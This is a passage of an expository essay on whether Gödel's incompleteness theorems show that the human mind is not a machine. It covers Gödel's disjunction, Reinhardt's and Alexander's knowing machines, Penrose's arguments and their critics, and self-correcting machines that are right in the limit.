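Second-order arithmetic, which deals with sets of numbers as well as numbers, proves Con(PA), third-order arithmetic proves that second-order arithmetic is consistent, and so on through stronger and stronger systems. Even if human reason can accept all of these systems, and so goes beyond each one, a single program might still produce everything that human reason could ever accept, provided that nobody could know with certainty that the program was correct. Gödel adds that a mind of this kind could not completely understand its own workings, and would mistake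 this inability for "boundlessness or inexhaustibility". His remark fits the experience of adding one consistency statement after another and always seeing a further one.

So Gödel concludes that at least one of two things is true:

1. The human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics.
2. There are problems about whole-number equations that no proof a human mind could conceive will ever settle.

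Both claims may be true. To prove that at least one is, suppose the first is false, so that some program prints exactly what the mind can prove, and let F be that program's formal system. The mind (suitably idealized) proves only truths, so F is sound and therefore consistent. Con(F) is then true, but F does not prove it, so the mind cannot prove it either. Nor can the mind prove ¬Con(F), because that is false. Con(F) is a never-halts sentence, so it is equivalent to the claim that a certain polynomial equation has no whole-number solutions.

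Gödel thought that either alternative would be "very decidedly opposed to materialist philosophy". The brain appears to be a finite machine, so a mind that surpasses all machines would not be just the working of a brain. And if there are mathematical questions we can never settle, he argued, then mathematics cannot be merely our creation, because a creator necessarily knows all the properties of what he creates. This second argument is weak. John Conway invented the Game of Life, in which a pattern of cells on a grid changes step by step according to simple rules. No program can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will die out. Conway chose the rules, but this gave him no special way of knowing all their consequences.

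Gödel believed the first alternative and rejected the second. He was convinced that the mind is not a machine and that human reason can in principle settle every mathematical question, but he did not think he could prove this. According to Koellner, he thought a proof needed a solution to the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. He told Wang that if someone resolved these paradoxes, there would be a clear proof that the mind is not a machine.

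### A logic of "I know"

In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt and others made Gödel's reasoning exact by adding a sign K to the language of arithmetic. KA means "I know A", where knowing something means being able to prove it in principle. Koellner states the basic axioms as follows:

- K1. I know every truth of elementary logic.
- K2. If I know A → B and I know A, then I know B.
- K3. If I know A, then A is true.
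- K4. If I know A, then I know that I know A.

The knower also knows these axioms and the axioms of PA. This knower is extremely idealized, since most truths of logic have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Koellner deliberately grants the opponents of mechanism all of these assumptions, because if they still can't refute mechanism, their failure is more significant.

Like "not", K attaches to a sentence and does not express a property of the sentence's code number. If it expressed such a property, the diagonal construction would yield a sentence that is true exactly when I do not know it, and the axioms would lead to a contradiction. Treating K as an operator avoids this, unless the knower can translate "I know A" into a statement about numbers.

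Adding the usual principles of truth gives a system that Koellner calls EAT. Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction in EAT, which supports Gödel's description of the disjunction as a "mathematically established fact", at least for anyone who accepts the axioms. EAT's truth predicate does not apply to sentences that themselves mention truth. In a sequel, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner shows that the disjunction is also provable in DTK, a system without this restriction.

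### Some machine, or this machine

The next question is whether these axioms allow the knower to be a machine. Koellner, following Reinhardt, separates three claims. In them, Fₑ is the set of sentences that the formal system with number e proves, and "K = Fₑ" means that these are exactly the arithmetical sentences I know.

| Claim | In symbols | Status in EAT |
|---|---|---|
| I am some machine | ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Consistent (Reinhardt) |
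| I know that I am some machine | K ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Consistent (conjectured by Reinhardt, proved by Timothy Carlson in 2000) |
| There is a particular machine that I know I am | ∃e K(K = Fₑ) | Inconsistent (Reinhardt) |

The last two differ only in the order of "I know" and "there is". A detective may know that there is a murderer among the guests without knowing which guest it is.

To see why the third claim fails, suppose I know that program e prints exactly the arithmetical sentences I know. The diagonal construction gives a sentence G that is true if and only if e does not print it.

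1. I know that G is true exactly if e does not print G, because this is a theorem of arithmetic.
2. I know that e prints G exactly if I know G, because I know my program.
3. So I know that G is true exactly if I do not know G.
4. I also know that if I know G, then G is true. By step 3, if G is true, I do not know it. So I know that I do not know G.
5. From steps 3 and 4, I can infer G. So I know G.
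6. But what I know is true, so by step 4 I do not know G. This is a contradiction.

Knowing the program lets me translate "I know G" into a statement about numbers, which brings back the paradox that the operator K was meant to avoid.

The argument does not depend on e being a program. It also works if we replace "e prints A" with any arithmetical formula that picks out the sentences I know, including formulas that describe sets no program could list. Even a mind that surpassed every machine would therefore be unable to recognise a correct arithmetical description of everything it knew about numbers, if there were one. So this inability, which Lucas treats as the mark of a machine, would not show that a mind was one.

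Reinhardt proved a related result about systems that may contain more than I know. If I know that such a system contains everything I know, then I also know that I can never know that the system is consistent.

For every program, then, the knower can prove that she does not know it to be her own. Lucas needs her to prove that it *isn't* her own, and Carlson's theorem shows that the axioms are not enough to prove that. According to Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, Carlson showed that a truthful knowing machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, without knowing which code. Everything such a machine knows is true of the ordinary numbers, so it is ω-consistent, although Lucas thought nobody could coherently hold its position.

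This shows that the axioms of EAT do not refute mechanism, but not that anyone is a machine. Stronger axioms about knowledge might refute mechanism. But the only assumption Koellner finds in Lucas's argument, or in Penrose's early one, that EAT seems to leave out is the claim to know that the machine in question is sound.

### A machine that knows its code

Step 4 of the contradiction assumes that the knower knows she is truthful. Samuel Alexander found that without this assumption, a machine can know exactly which program it is. In *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012), he divides axioms into global ones, which the knower fully trusts, and local ones, which are true but which the knower may not know. He makes K3 local, so everything the machine knows is still true, but the machine does not know that it is.

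His 2013 paper constructs the machine directly, using the recursion theorem.

1. For each number n, write down a list of axioms that includes PA, K1, K2 and K4. Add the statement "I know A exactly if program n prints A" for each sentence A, and add that the machine knows everything on the list.
2. From n, one can compute the number f(n) of a program that prints all the consequences of this list.
3. By the recursion theorem, there is an n for which program n prints exactly what program f(n) prints. Choose that n.
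4. Let the machine know exactly the consequences of its list. These are what program n prints, so what the list states about the machine's program is correct.

Alexander then checks that all the other axioms are also true of the ordinary numbers. The machine therefore knows only truths, including what its own code is. It differs from the inconsistent program p in that its axioms specify its program but don't state that the program is correct.

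Because the machine can translate "I know A" into "program n prints A", the proof of Löb's theorem applies to its knowledge. It therefore knows "if I know A, then A" only when it already knows A, so it does not even know that it is consistent. It has a complete and correct description of its own program, but it cannot conclude from this that the program makes no mistakes.

Carlson's machine was much harder to construct, and his proof relied on deep theorems about ordinals. Alexander attributes the difficulty to the requirement that the machine know its own truthfulness. An ordinary computer resembles Alexander's machine, at least in that anyone can give it a copy of its program. Lucas thinks that people are confident of their own consistency and have no such copy. If he is right, we are in much the same position as Carlson's machine, so these two traits don't show that we aren't machines.

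Alexander's dissertation extends the question to machines that know about one another. If the machines are ordered so that every chain of earlier and earlier machines ends, each machine can know the exact code of every machine, including itself, and also know that all the machines before it are truthful. If some chain never ends, this is impossible, provided that the machines know some elementary facts about computable ordinals. So one machine can know another's program and also know that the other is truthful. But two machines that know their own and each other's programs cannot both know that the other is truthful, because each could then learn from the other that it is truthful itself, and the contradiction would return.

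## Penrose's two arguments, and his step to consciousness and physics

Carlson's machine knows that it is truthful but not which machine it is, and the reverse is true of Alexander's machine. Penrose thinks that human mathematicians are in neither position, because he thinks they are not machines. He published his first argument for this in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), which also contains his second.

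### The first argument

Penrose starts from programs instead of formal systems. Let A be a procedure that takes two numbers, q and n, and tries to establish that program number q never halts on input n. A halts if it succeeds and runs forever otherwise. A is sound if it halts only when program q in fact never halts on n.

1. Suppose we always give A the same number twice. What A does then depends only on that one number, so some program, say number k, does the same. On input n, program k does whatever A does with the pair (n, n).
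2. Now give program k its own number as input. It does whatever A does with (k, k), which is to try to establish that program k never halts on input k.
3. If A halted, program k would halt too. But by halting, A would signal that program k never halts. A sound procedure cannot make this mistake, so A does not halt.
4. So program k never halts on input k, and A never establishes this.

Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow these steps and so learn something that A cannot establish. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true.

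This much is correct, and both Chalmers and the computer scientist Drew McDermott accept it. In his review of the book, McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong* calls the argument convincing but a bit of an anticlimax, because he thinks no sensible person supposes that mathematicians embody a sound algorithm. Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics in the journal *Psyche*, observed that none of them had disputed the conclusion. That conclusion is close to what Gödel said in 1951, and it is compatible with mathematicians using a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound.

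Penrose recalls learning Gödel's theorem in 1952 or 1953, as a graduate student sitting in on a logic course at Cambridge. Until then, his view of the mind had been close to what people now call strong AI, and he had worried that the theorem put some truths beyond human reason. The lectures convinced him that it instead showed how to go beyond any set of rules that one can trust.

The logician Feferman found several technical errors when he reviewed the book. The worst was that Penrose treated the statement that a system is ω-consistent as a never-halts sentence, when it has a more complicated form. Penrose corrected this error in later printings. Feferman did not think the errors were enough by themselves to defeat Penrose's case.

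Feferman had a more serious objection to Penrose's account of how we come to know that a system is sound. Penrose says we understand what the system is about and see that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. But we can also learn that G(F) is true in other ways. Proof theorists can sometimes show that a doubtful system is consistent if a more trusted one is, without deciding what the doubtful one describes. According to Feferman, all the mathematics that science uses can apparently be formalized in a system whose consistency reduces in this way to that of PA. A program given the trusted system could find the same proof, so this kind of knowledge doesn't distinguish people from machines.

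### Could we use a sound procedure without recognising it?

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose tries to rule out the possibility that we use a sound procedure but cannot know it is sound. Suppose that a formal system F, consisting of axioms and rules, captures our reasoning. We accept each axiom, since F proves it and F proves only what we can. It is also implausible that our mathematics depends on rules that we find "fundamentally dubious", so we must be able to see that each rule is valid, and therefore that F is sound.

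Chalmers replies that this describes only one kind of program. A simulation of a whole brain would take in a statement and eventually answer yes or no, without being divided into axioms and rules. Craig's lemma guarantees that a matching formal system exists, but a rule of that system might be about as complicated as the brain itself. In that case, we couldn't analyse the rule well enough to see that it is valid, even though it wouldn't seem dubious to us.

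Chalmers suspects that even someone who builds machines out of explicit logical rules could make a similar reply. We can check the methods of everyday mathematics, but Penrose's argument applies to the unusual methods by which we count through the ordinals to reach one Gödel sentence after another. Near the limit of that ability, we may correctly use a rule whose validity is too complicated for us to establish.

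In his 1996 reply, Penrose says that he meant to show only that such a procedure is far-fetched, not that it is impossible. It would have to prove some things that ZF cannot, and our remote ancestors had no use for those. He thinks natural selection is much more likely to have favoured a general quality of understanding, which he takes to be non-computational. But a general ability can reach far beyond the tasks it evolved for, whether or not a program could have it. Being able to follow an argument, and to ask whether one should trust its premises, is useful to a hunter and also to a set theorist. Penrose needs a reason to think that no program could have this general ability, and the evolutionary story doesn't give him one. (He also asks how engineers could produce such a program by training robots, which raises separate questions about error.)

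He adds that mathematicians believe they are "really doing what they think they are doing" and not blindly following some unfathomable algorithm. They are probably right, but a program that simulates their brain cells could still match their conclusions. Feferman makes the related point that mathematicians find proofs through hunches, insight and experience, for which there are no general rules, rather than by running through all possible texts. He found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but wrote that Penrose's argument from Gödel did nothing to strengthen that conviction.

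McDermott objects to the word "system". A computer is a formal system in the sense that fixed rules determine its next state from its present one. Those rules can be consistent even when the sentences on the screen are not. He imagines a program that answers every input P with "P and not-P". Its rules are consistent because they never put the computer into two states at once. He then alters the program so that it answers "False" to "The earth is flat" but still contradicts itself about everything else. If McDermott saw the listing of the program he himself runs on, he would have no reason to think its conclusions were always correct ("quite the contrary!").

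This is right about programs in general, but Penrose meant only the conclusions that a mathematician regards as unassailable, which he marks with a star. McDermott complains that these conclusions must be both informal and guaranteed accurate, and he can't see how that is possible. Penrose replies that his whole point is that no computational guarantee could achieve it. If we can guarantee a set of rules, we can also guarantee their Gödel sentence, which the rules do not prove. This assumes that we have such a guarantee, but a mathematician who regards her starred conclusions as certain does seem committed to saying that they are all true, whatever program produced them. The second argument begins from this commitment.

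### The second argument

Most reviewers missed the second argument, which puzzled Penrose because he regarded it as the central new one in the book. He summarizes it near the end of a long chapter, in a dialogue between a robot mathematician and the engineer who built it. The engineer leads the robot through the reasoning, and the robot, which refuses to doubt its own infallibility, goes mad. McDermott thought the robot should simply have admitted to making occasional mistakes.

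In Penrose's 1996 version, "I am F" is shorthand for "F captures all the methods of mathematical proof that are humanly accessible". F′ is F with "I am F" added as an axiom. The argument can be set out in six steps.

1. Suppose that I am F. My methods of proof lead only to truths, so F is sound.
2. On the same supposition, the extra axiom of F′ is true. Adding a truth to a sound system gives a sound system, so F′ is sound.
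3. So G(F′) is true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. Steps 1 to 3 establish a conditional that no longer depends on the supposition: if I am F, then G(F′).
5. If I am F, then F proves whatever I can establish, including this conditional. F′ proves the conditional too, and it has "I am F" as an axiom. So F′ proves G(F′).
6. This contradicts step 3, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

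Lucas supposed that he was the machine T and inferred G(T), but T can make the same inference. Penrose uses this by including the supposition that he is F in the larger system F′. When F reproduces his reasoning, F′ therefore proves its own Gödel sentence.

In the second argument, F's soundness follows from the supposition that I am F. Nobody has to establish it by inspecting F, so F's complexity doesn't matter and the objection that defeated the first argument doesn't apply.

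Chalmers restated the argument with a stronger supposition, "I know that I am F", and took it to show that I cannot know which system I am. Penrose replied that he needs only "I am F". On his version, a mathematician could not be identical to any system that anyone might show her, even if she had no grounds for believing that it was hers. This would rule out a neuroscientist finding her program by examining her brain. It would also go beyond Reinhardt's result, which excluded only a machine that knows which machine it is. Chalmers thought the argument avoided the obvious flaws of earlier versions and said he could not think of a decisive refutation.

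### The same contradiction without a machine

On reflection, Chalmers came to suspect the assumption in step 1 that I *know* my methods lead only to truths. With a derivation that he credits to Daryl McCullough, he argues that this assumption produces a contradiction by itself. Write B(A) for "I believe A", where the belief is unassailable. The believer can do basic arithmetic and satisfies the three derivability conditions, with belief in place of provability. The first condition, for example, becomes "if I can assert A, I can assert B(A)", where "assert" means assert with complete confidence. The believer is also sure of being consistent, and so can assert "I do not believe 0 = 1". A contradiction follows:

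1. The diagonal construction gives a sentence D for which I can assert D ↔ ¬B(D).
2. As in the proof of the second incompleteness theorem, the three conditions let me assert that if I believe D, I believe 0 = 1.
3. I can assert that I do not believe 0 = 1, so I can assert that I do not believe D.
4. By step 1, that amounts to D, so I can assert D.
5. By the first condition, I can assert that I believe D, which contradicts step 3.

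A mind that no program could imitate would reach the same contradiction under these assumptions, so the contradiction is no evidence against mechanism. Chalmers concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption, and thinks we should instead give up the assumption that we are certain of our own consistency. Perhaps we are sound, he says, but we cannot know it unassailably.

The diagonal construction requires "I believe" to express a property of sentences' code numbers. Reinhardt avoided the paradox by treating "I know" as an operator like "not" instead. Penrose can't easily do the same, because "I am F" compares what I can establish with a list of sentences, and so treats being established as a property of sentences.

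### Penrose's reply about restricted belief

Penrose thought it far too drastic to say that we can't know we are sound. Mathematicians trust their methods of proof, and the point of a proof is to produce belief. He blamed the contradiction on letting a belief system assert any kind of sentence. Mathematicians had already learned to talk about sets, and sets of sets, without talking about the set of all sets. In the same way, he argued, a system can believe in itself if it may assert only never-halts sentences.

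To show that this is possible, he describes an oracle, which asserts a never-halts sentence exactly if the sentence is true.

No program could do this. The oracle can also reflect privately on anything, including the fact that everything it asserts is true. The diagonal sentence for the oracle amounts to "the oracle does not assert this sentence". The oracle doesn't assert it because it is not a never-halts sentence, so it is true and no contradiction follows.

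The example works, but the oracle's confidence in its own soundness doesn't affect what it asserts. A machine can have this kind of confidence too. For example, a program could print the never-halts sentences that PA proves and store the sentence "everything I print is true" in a file it never reads. If PA is consistent, the stored sentence is true, and storing it leads to no contradiction.

The second argument, by contrast, requires my confidence in my own soundness to lead me to a new sentence, G(F′). Two of its steps fail if we restrict belief to sentences of the form "this computation never halts". Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, shows that the corresponding steps of his formal version fail if we restrict its assumptions to arithmetical sentences, and Penrose's restriction allows even fewer sentences.

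Step 2 fails if "sound" means only that a system proves no false never-halts sentence, because adding a true axiom to a sound system can then make it unsound. For example, PA plus ¬Con(PA) becomes inconsistent if we add the true axiom Con(PA). Step 5 also fails under this restriction. "If I am F, then G(F′)" is partly about me, so it is not a never-halts sentence. Being F now means only that F proves the same never-halts sentences as I can, so F need not prove the conditional, and F′ need not prove G(F′).

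Penrose could repair the argument by changing the definition of F′, and his book does something close to this for its robots. Let F′ consist of the never-halts sentences that I would accept on the supposition that a certain program governs all my reasoning, including my reasoning from suppositions. If the supposition is true, and I never go wrong in reasoning from a true supposition, then everything in F′ is true. A program can list F′, so G(F′) is a never-halts sentence, and it is true. But I have now accepted G(F′) on that supposition, so it belongs to F′, which is a contradiction. The contradiction does not arise for the oracle, because its diagonal sentence is not a never-halts sentence.

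This version does use the supposition that I am a machine, so the Chalmers–McCullough derivation no longer refutes it. But a machine could reason in the same way. Given a program that is in fact its own, it supposes that it runs on this program, trusts its own reasoning, derives a contradiction, and concludes that it does not run on the program. The machine has followed Penrose's argument, but its conclusion is false because it wrongly assumed that it never errs in reasoning from a true supposition. A person who follows the same steps needs some reason beyond her own confidence to think that this assumption is true of her, since the machine was equally confident.

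### What the logicians found

After Per Lindström discussed Penrose's second argument in a 2001 paper, logicians tried to determine exactly where it fails. They mostly agree that it is inconclusive, but the reason is less obvious than with Lucas's argument. Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, Truth, and Penrose's New Argument*, finds that Penrose seems to use notions of truth and knowability that apply to all sentences, including sentences about truth and knowability. Such notions make the premises inconsistent. The usual ways of restricting these notions either invalidate the reasoning or depend on assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

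Stern shows how little it takes to produce the inconsistency. His first reconstruction of the argument uses just two principles about what a human mind can prove, where K(A) means that it can prove A:

- If K(A), then A.
- Whatever we have derived, we may prefix with K.

The contradiction again comes from a sentence that is true exactly when the mind cannot prove it. Because the two principles lead to a contradiction, they imply every statement, including each step of Penrose's argument. John Myhill and Richard Montague published results of this kind in the early 1960s, long before Penrose's argument.

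It might help to state the principles with a separate notion of truth, so that whatever the mind can prove is *true*, and to adopt a consistent theory of truth. Koellner took this approach in the second part of his study, using the system DTK. In DTK, one may infer "A is true" or "A is knowable" from A only after showing that A is determinate, which roughly means that it has a settled truth value. He found that Penrose's argument is invalid in this system. DTK also neither proves nor refutes either half of Gödel's disjunction, even with stronger principles about what a mind can prove. Koellner also gives reasons to expect that no plausible change to the theory of truth would help.

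A later article, *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, defends the two steps that Koellner rejected. He had objected that they apply the rules for truth and knowledge to sentences that are not determinate. The article proposes interpreting these sentences as arithmetical, which would make the steps legitimate, but it still finds the argument partly inconclusive.

Stern examined a reconstruction close to Koellner's and reached a harsher verdict, calling Penrose's argument "simply incoherent". Step 2 has a gap because it needs the further claim that whatever follows from truths by the rules of F is itself true. The principles of truth required to fill this gap and a smaller one are jointly inconsistent. They remain inconsistent even if some of them are restricted, rather artificially, to sentences that do not use the word "true".

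Stern does construct a theory of truth and provability in which a different argument, using Penrose's general strategy, validly shows that the mind is not a machine. But the argument relies on a feature of the theory that he regards as pathological. All theories that avoid the paradoxes have some odd features, and he sees no reason to believe a conclusion about minds that depends on one of them. A mechanist can also avoid the conclusion by choosing another theory of truth.

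### From insight to physics

Penrose wanted these arguments to lead to a new science of consciousness. His route has several stages:

1. No program can do everything that mathematical insight can do.
2. Mathematical insight requires conscious understanding, so some of what a conscious brain does is not computable.
3. The brain is a physical object, so some physical process is not computable.
4. Known physics offers no suitable process, so we need new physics.
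5. The new physics operates in the brain, probably inside neurons.

According to McDermott, the later stages of Penrose's reasoning depend entirely on the argument from Gödel for their plausibility. Penrose partly disagrees because he thinks physics needs a revolution whether or not it explains the mind.

In a summary of *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose places the non-computable process in the "no-man's-land between quantum and classical physics". In quantum theory, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several alternatives, which changes smoothly according to an equation. When someone measures the particle, only one alternative appears. Physicists disagree about what happens in between. Penrose thinks a superposition of different arrangements of matter is unstable because each arrangement gives space-time a different shape. He thinks that once enough mass is involved, the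 superposition becomes just one of them, with or without an observer.

He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes in neurons and other cells. The proteins in many microtubules would enter a joint superposition of different shapes. When the superposition collapsed to one set of shapes, the strengths of many connections between neurons could change together, over an area containing at least thousands of neurons.

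The selection must not be computable, and it must not be purely random, because adding a randomizer to a machine does not get around Gödel's theorem. But in the related theories of collapse that Penrose cites, the selection is random. He therefore needs an unknown law of another kind, and he admits that his reasons for expecting one are far from conclusive. He also accepted the physicist Stanley Klein's objection that it is hard to see how a delicate quantum state could survive in microtubules, let alone spread between neurons, and he called this a fundamental problem for the proposal.

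The philosopher Tim Maudlin questioned whether anyone could observe that a physical process is not computable. Much as Boyer had argued against Lucas, he argued that some program could reproduce a person's finite lifetime output. Penrose answered that the same reasoning would make every physical theory untestable, since astronomers also have only finitely many observations. Physicists don't test determinism directly either. They test a theory in other ways, and if it does well, they accept what it implies about determinism. This is a good answer, but it requires a theory to test, and Penrose doesn't have one yet.

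A deeper difficulty is that the diagonal argument applies to oracle machines as well as to ordinary programs. Suppose we give computers an extra instruction that correctly tells them whether any ordinary program halts. These enhanced computers still cannot determine which of them halt. A second oracle could determine this, but computers equipped with it would have the same limitation. Penrose grants this, and says that by his own arguments the missing theory cannot be an oracle theory of this kind at any level that a computable ordinal can label, and that even this may not be the limit.

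So Penrose needs more than a non-computable process in the brain. If physicists found one and described it exactly, and the description specified which mathematical sentences a person could establish, his reasoning would apply to that description too. The person would suppose that it was correct, infer that it was sound, and go beyond it. The argument therefore threatens any exact theory of a mathematician, computable or not. Penrose accepts that understanding begins to look "very mysterious". It seems more likely that the argument proves too much. His self-trusting oracle doesn't solve this problem, since he denies that we are oracles of that kind.

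### Simulating awareness and explaining it

Penrose also moves from insight to awareness without much argument. McDermott notes that he treats insight, awareness and free will as aspects of a single thing called consciousness, and wonders where this leaves five-year-old children. Chalmers separates three questions that are easy to run together:

- What does it take to *simulate* the physical behaviour of a conscious being?
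- What does it take to *produce* awareness?
- What does it take to *explain* awareness?

Each question has three possible answers: "computation is enough", "physics is enough, but computation isn't", and "not even physics is enough", which gives 27 combinations. Chalmers thinks that the right computation would reproduce our behaviour and produce awareness, but that neither computation nor physics alone would explain why that computation produces awareness. John Searle, who argued that a computer manipulating symbols understands nothing, can accept that a program might simulate the brain and still deny that it would be aware. Chalmers reads Penrose as answering "physics, but not computation" to all three.

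The arguments from Gödel concern only the first question. If they worked, they would show that no computer could match everything a mathematician can do. They would leave open whether a less capable computer could be aware of anything, as a person who has never heard of Gödel is. If they fail, as they seem to, Searle's and Chalmers's views both remain possible.

The microtubule proposal doesn't answer the third question either. Penrose, like many people, finds it hard to see why carrying out a computation should give rise to an inner life. Chalmers points out that it is equally hard to see why a quantum process in a protein tube should. Feferman thought that Penrose was merely replacing one "nothing but" theory of the mind with another. Penrose replied that the new physics might be so unlike the old that mentality would no longer seem foreign to it, and that psychology and biology would have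 to contribute as well. He may be right, but nobody has written down the theory he hopes for.

Philosophers still discuss both ideas, but can now treat them separately. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) classify fourteen objections to the possibility of conscious digital computers. They list the Lucas–Penrose argument as an objection about what computers can do, and the view that consciousness depends on quantum properties as a separate objection about what computers are made of. They take no side on either. Someone could accept the quantum view while believing that a computer can prove every theorem a person can, in which case their view would not depend on Gödel's theorem.

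## Machines that make mistakes and correct them

Penrose built his case on conclusions that a mathematician would never take back. Most conclusions that people and computers reach can be revised, and in 1961 Lucas considered whether a machine could escape Gödel's theorems by correcting itself. He thought that "a fallible but self-correcting machine would still be subject to Goedel's results." Whether he was right depends on whether we count everything the machine ever asserts as its output, or only what it never withdraws.

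### Rogers's machine

Lucas took his example of a self-correcting machine from Hartley Rogers. The machine starts with ordinary axioms. Now and then it picks a sentence that it has neither proved nor disproved, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and adds it as a new axiom. If the addition later leads to a contradiction, the machine drops it and accepts its negation. The machine can therefore assert sentences that don't follow from its original axioms.

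Lucas asked how the machine should choose which sentences to add as axioms. Suppose it starts from PA. It can't add every undecided sentence, because G(PA) and ¬G(PA) are both undecided and contradict each other. If it adds whichever it comes to first, it may pick ¬G(PA). PA plus ¬G(PA) is consistent if PA is, so the machine will never find a contradiction that leads it to drop the false axiom. Lucas thought a machine liable to such "infelicities" would not be a model of a mind.

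The objection is sound, because this machine detects an error only if the error produces a contradiction. But for this pair, the machine can avoid the problem by always trying the never-halts sentence, G(PA), first. A false never-halts sentence always produces a contradiction, whereas a false claim that a program *does* halt may not.

Lucas replied more generally to any such remedy that a rule for choosing axioms is still a rule, so even if the machine accepts them only provisionally, we can "set about doing a Goedel on this system, as on any other". This requires that a program can list the added axioms, a condition given in a footnote. If the machine chooses axioms at random, he says, we can't outsmart it, but nobody would mistake it for something intelligent.

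A program can list every axiom that Rogers's machine adds. But the list includes axioms the machine later drops, so it may be inconsistent, and then Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. The axioms that the machine adds and never drops may well be consistent, but perhaps no program can list them, because the machine may never finish testing them. Lucas needs a set of axioms that is consistent and that a program can list. A consistent machine that never retracts anything provides one, but a machine that corrects itself may not.

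### Suppressing a contradiction

Lucas also imagined an inconsistent machine with a stop-rule that hides its inconsistency, and he gave two versions. In one, whenever the machine has proved both a sentence and its negation, it compares the proofs and rejects the longer. In the other, it ranks its axioms and rules in advance, checks which of them the contradiction needed, and rejects the one ranked last.

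Lucas found both rules repugnant to logic, because a form of argument that is valid when it leads somewhere convenient is also valid when it doesn't. A man who uses a rule, then refuses to apply it when he sees that it will catch him out, is still inconsistent. Lucas says that people also try out doubtful axioms, but reject them altogether once a contradiction appears.

This complaint is fair to the first rule, which throws away a conclusion and keeps everything that led to it, but less fair to the second. If the machine permanently stops using the last-ranked axiom, it has done what Lucas praises people for doing. The ranking may be arbitrary, and the machine may reject the wrong axiom, but logicians also had to decide what to give up when naive set theory turned out to be inconsistent.

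### Right in the end

Turing thought that fallibility answered the Gödelian objection to machine intelligence. He told the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). That year he also contrasted a machine, which cannot tell all the provable formulas of a system from the unprovable ones, with a mathematician, who would look for new methods of proof. In *The Mathematical Objection*, Copeland (2008) asks whether an idealized mathematician's sequence of new methods is always computable. If a program could produce the sequence and never withdrew a method, the results would belong to a formal system, but they might not if it sometimes withdrew one.

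Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold made the second possibility precise in 1965, in consecutive papers in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. They studied procedures that may change their answer to a question finitely many times but must eventually settle on the right one, without any signal that the answer is final. Such a procedure can be written as a program g that takes a question x and a time t and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. It is correct in the limit if, for each x, g(x, t) is the right answer from some time onwards.

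A simple machine of this kind deals with never-halts sentences.

1. It begins by accepting "program e never halts" for every number e.
2. It runs all the programs side by side, bringing in a new one at each round and running each a little further.
3. If program e halts, the machine withdraws the sentence about e and never reinstates it.

The machine starts by accepting that a program searching for a counterexample to Euler's conjecture about fifth powers never halts. When the search reaches the counterexample that Lander and Parkin found, the program halts and the machine withdraws the sentence. Con(PA) is equivalent to the claim that a program searching for a contradiction in PA never halts. If PA is consistent, the machine accepts Con(PA) at the start and never withdraws it.

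Each verdict changes at most once, and the sentences that are never retracted are exactly the true never-halts sentences. These include Con(T) and G(T) for every consistent system T, and no consistent formal system proves them all. Penrose's self-trusting oracle was not a program, but a program can reach all the same verdicts if it is allowed to revise them.

A sentence's program may halt at the next step, however long the sentence has survived. The machine could mark some survivors as safe by proving them in PA, but no program can mark exactly the true ones. If one could, we could find out whether any given program halts by running it and waiting until either it halted or its sentence was marked safe. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every program.

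This machine accepts every statement of a certain form until something proves that statement wrong, and until then it treats consistent and inconsistent systems alike, so it is no great logician. Lucas could fairly object that seeing that G(T) is true takes more than not having given it up yet. But his own 1961 account of arithmetic is fairly similar. He says we have a system that is consistent "to the best of our knowledge and belief", and that we would recast it if we found a contradiction.

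Other questions require more changes of answer. To decide whether exactly one of two programs halts, a machine can start with no, switch to yes when one of them halts, and switch back to no if the other also halts. For some kinds of question, such as whether a given program halts on every input, no procedure is correct in the limit.

### Drawing the consequences

So far the machine doesn't draw conclusions from the sentences it accepts. Suppose it also accepts PA and whatever it can derive from PA together with the never-halts sentences it hasn't retracted. Its reasons for some verdicts may then keep changing forever.

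Let F be the sentence "there are only finitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2", and suppose that F is false, as most mathematicians expect. For each n, "there is no such pair beyond n" is a never-halts sentence, and F follows from it. The machine will find a pair beyond 1,000 and withdraw the sentence for n = 1,000, and later it will do the same for a million. But there is always some larger number beyond which it has not found a pair. So it can go on deriving F forever, each time from a sentence that it later withdraws.

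Jeroslow (1975), in *Experimental Logics and Δ⁰₂-Theories*, introduced experimental logics, a general notion that covers such machines. Logicians call a set Δ⁰₂ if some program is correct about it in the limit. An experimental logic H comes with a program that determines, for any time t, whether H accepts y as a justification of the sentence x at t. The definitions that follow come from Godziszewski's *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*.

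- A sentence is *recurring* if, however late it is, H will accept it again. The recurring sentences are H's theorems.
- A sentence is *stable* if, from some time on, H always accepts it on the strength of one and the same justification.
- H is *convergent* if every recurring sentence is stable.

If F is false, it is recurring but not stable, so the machine that draws consequences is not convergent. The sets of theorems of convergent experimental logics are exactly the sets whose membership some program decides correctly in the limit.

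Jeroslow proved that if H is a consistent, convergent experimental logic whose theorems include those of PA and are closed under logical inference, then some true never-halts sentence is not a theorem of H.

Godziszewski's proof and a slightly shorter one both use a sentence D, which comes from the diagonal construction. PA proves that D is equivalent to "there is a time after which H never accepts D".

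1. Suppose that D is a theorem of H. Since H is convergent, there are a time t and a justification y such that H accepts D because of y at every moment from t on. That is a true never-halts sentence, because a program can watch H from t onwards and halt if H ever stops accepting y. If H proved this sentence, it would also prove that D is false, and H would be inconsistent.
2. Suppose instead that D is not a theorem of H. Then there is a time t after which H never accepts D. That is also a true never-halts sentence. If H proved it, H would prove D, contrary to the supposition.

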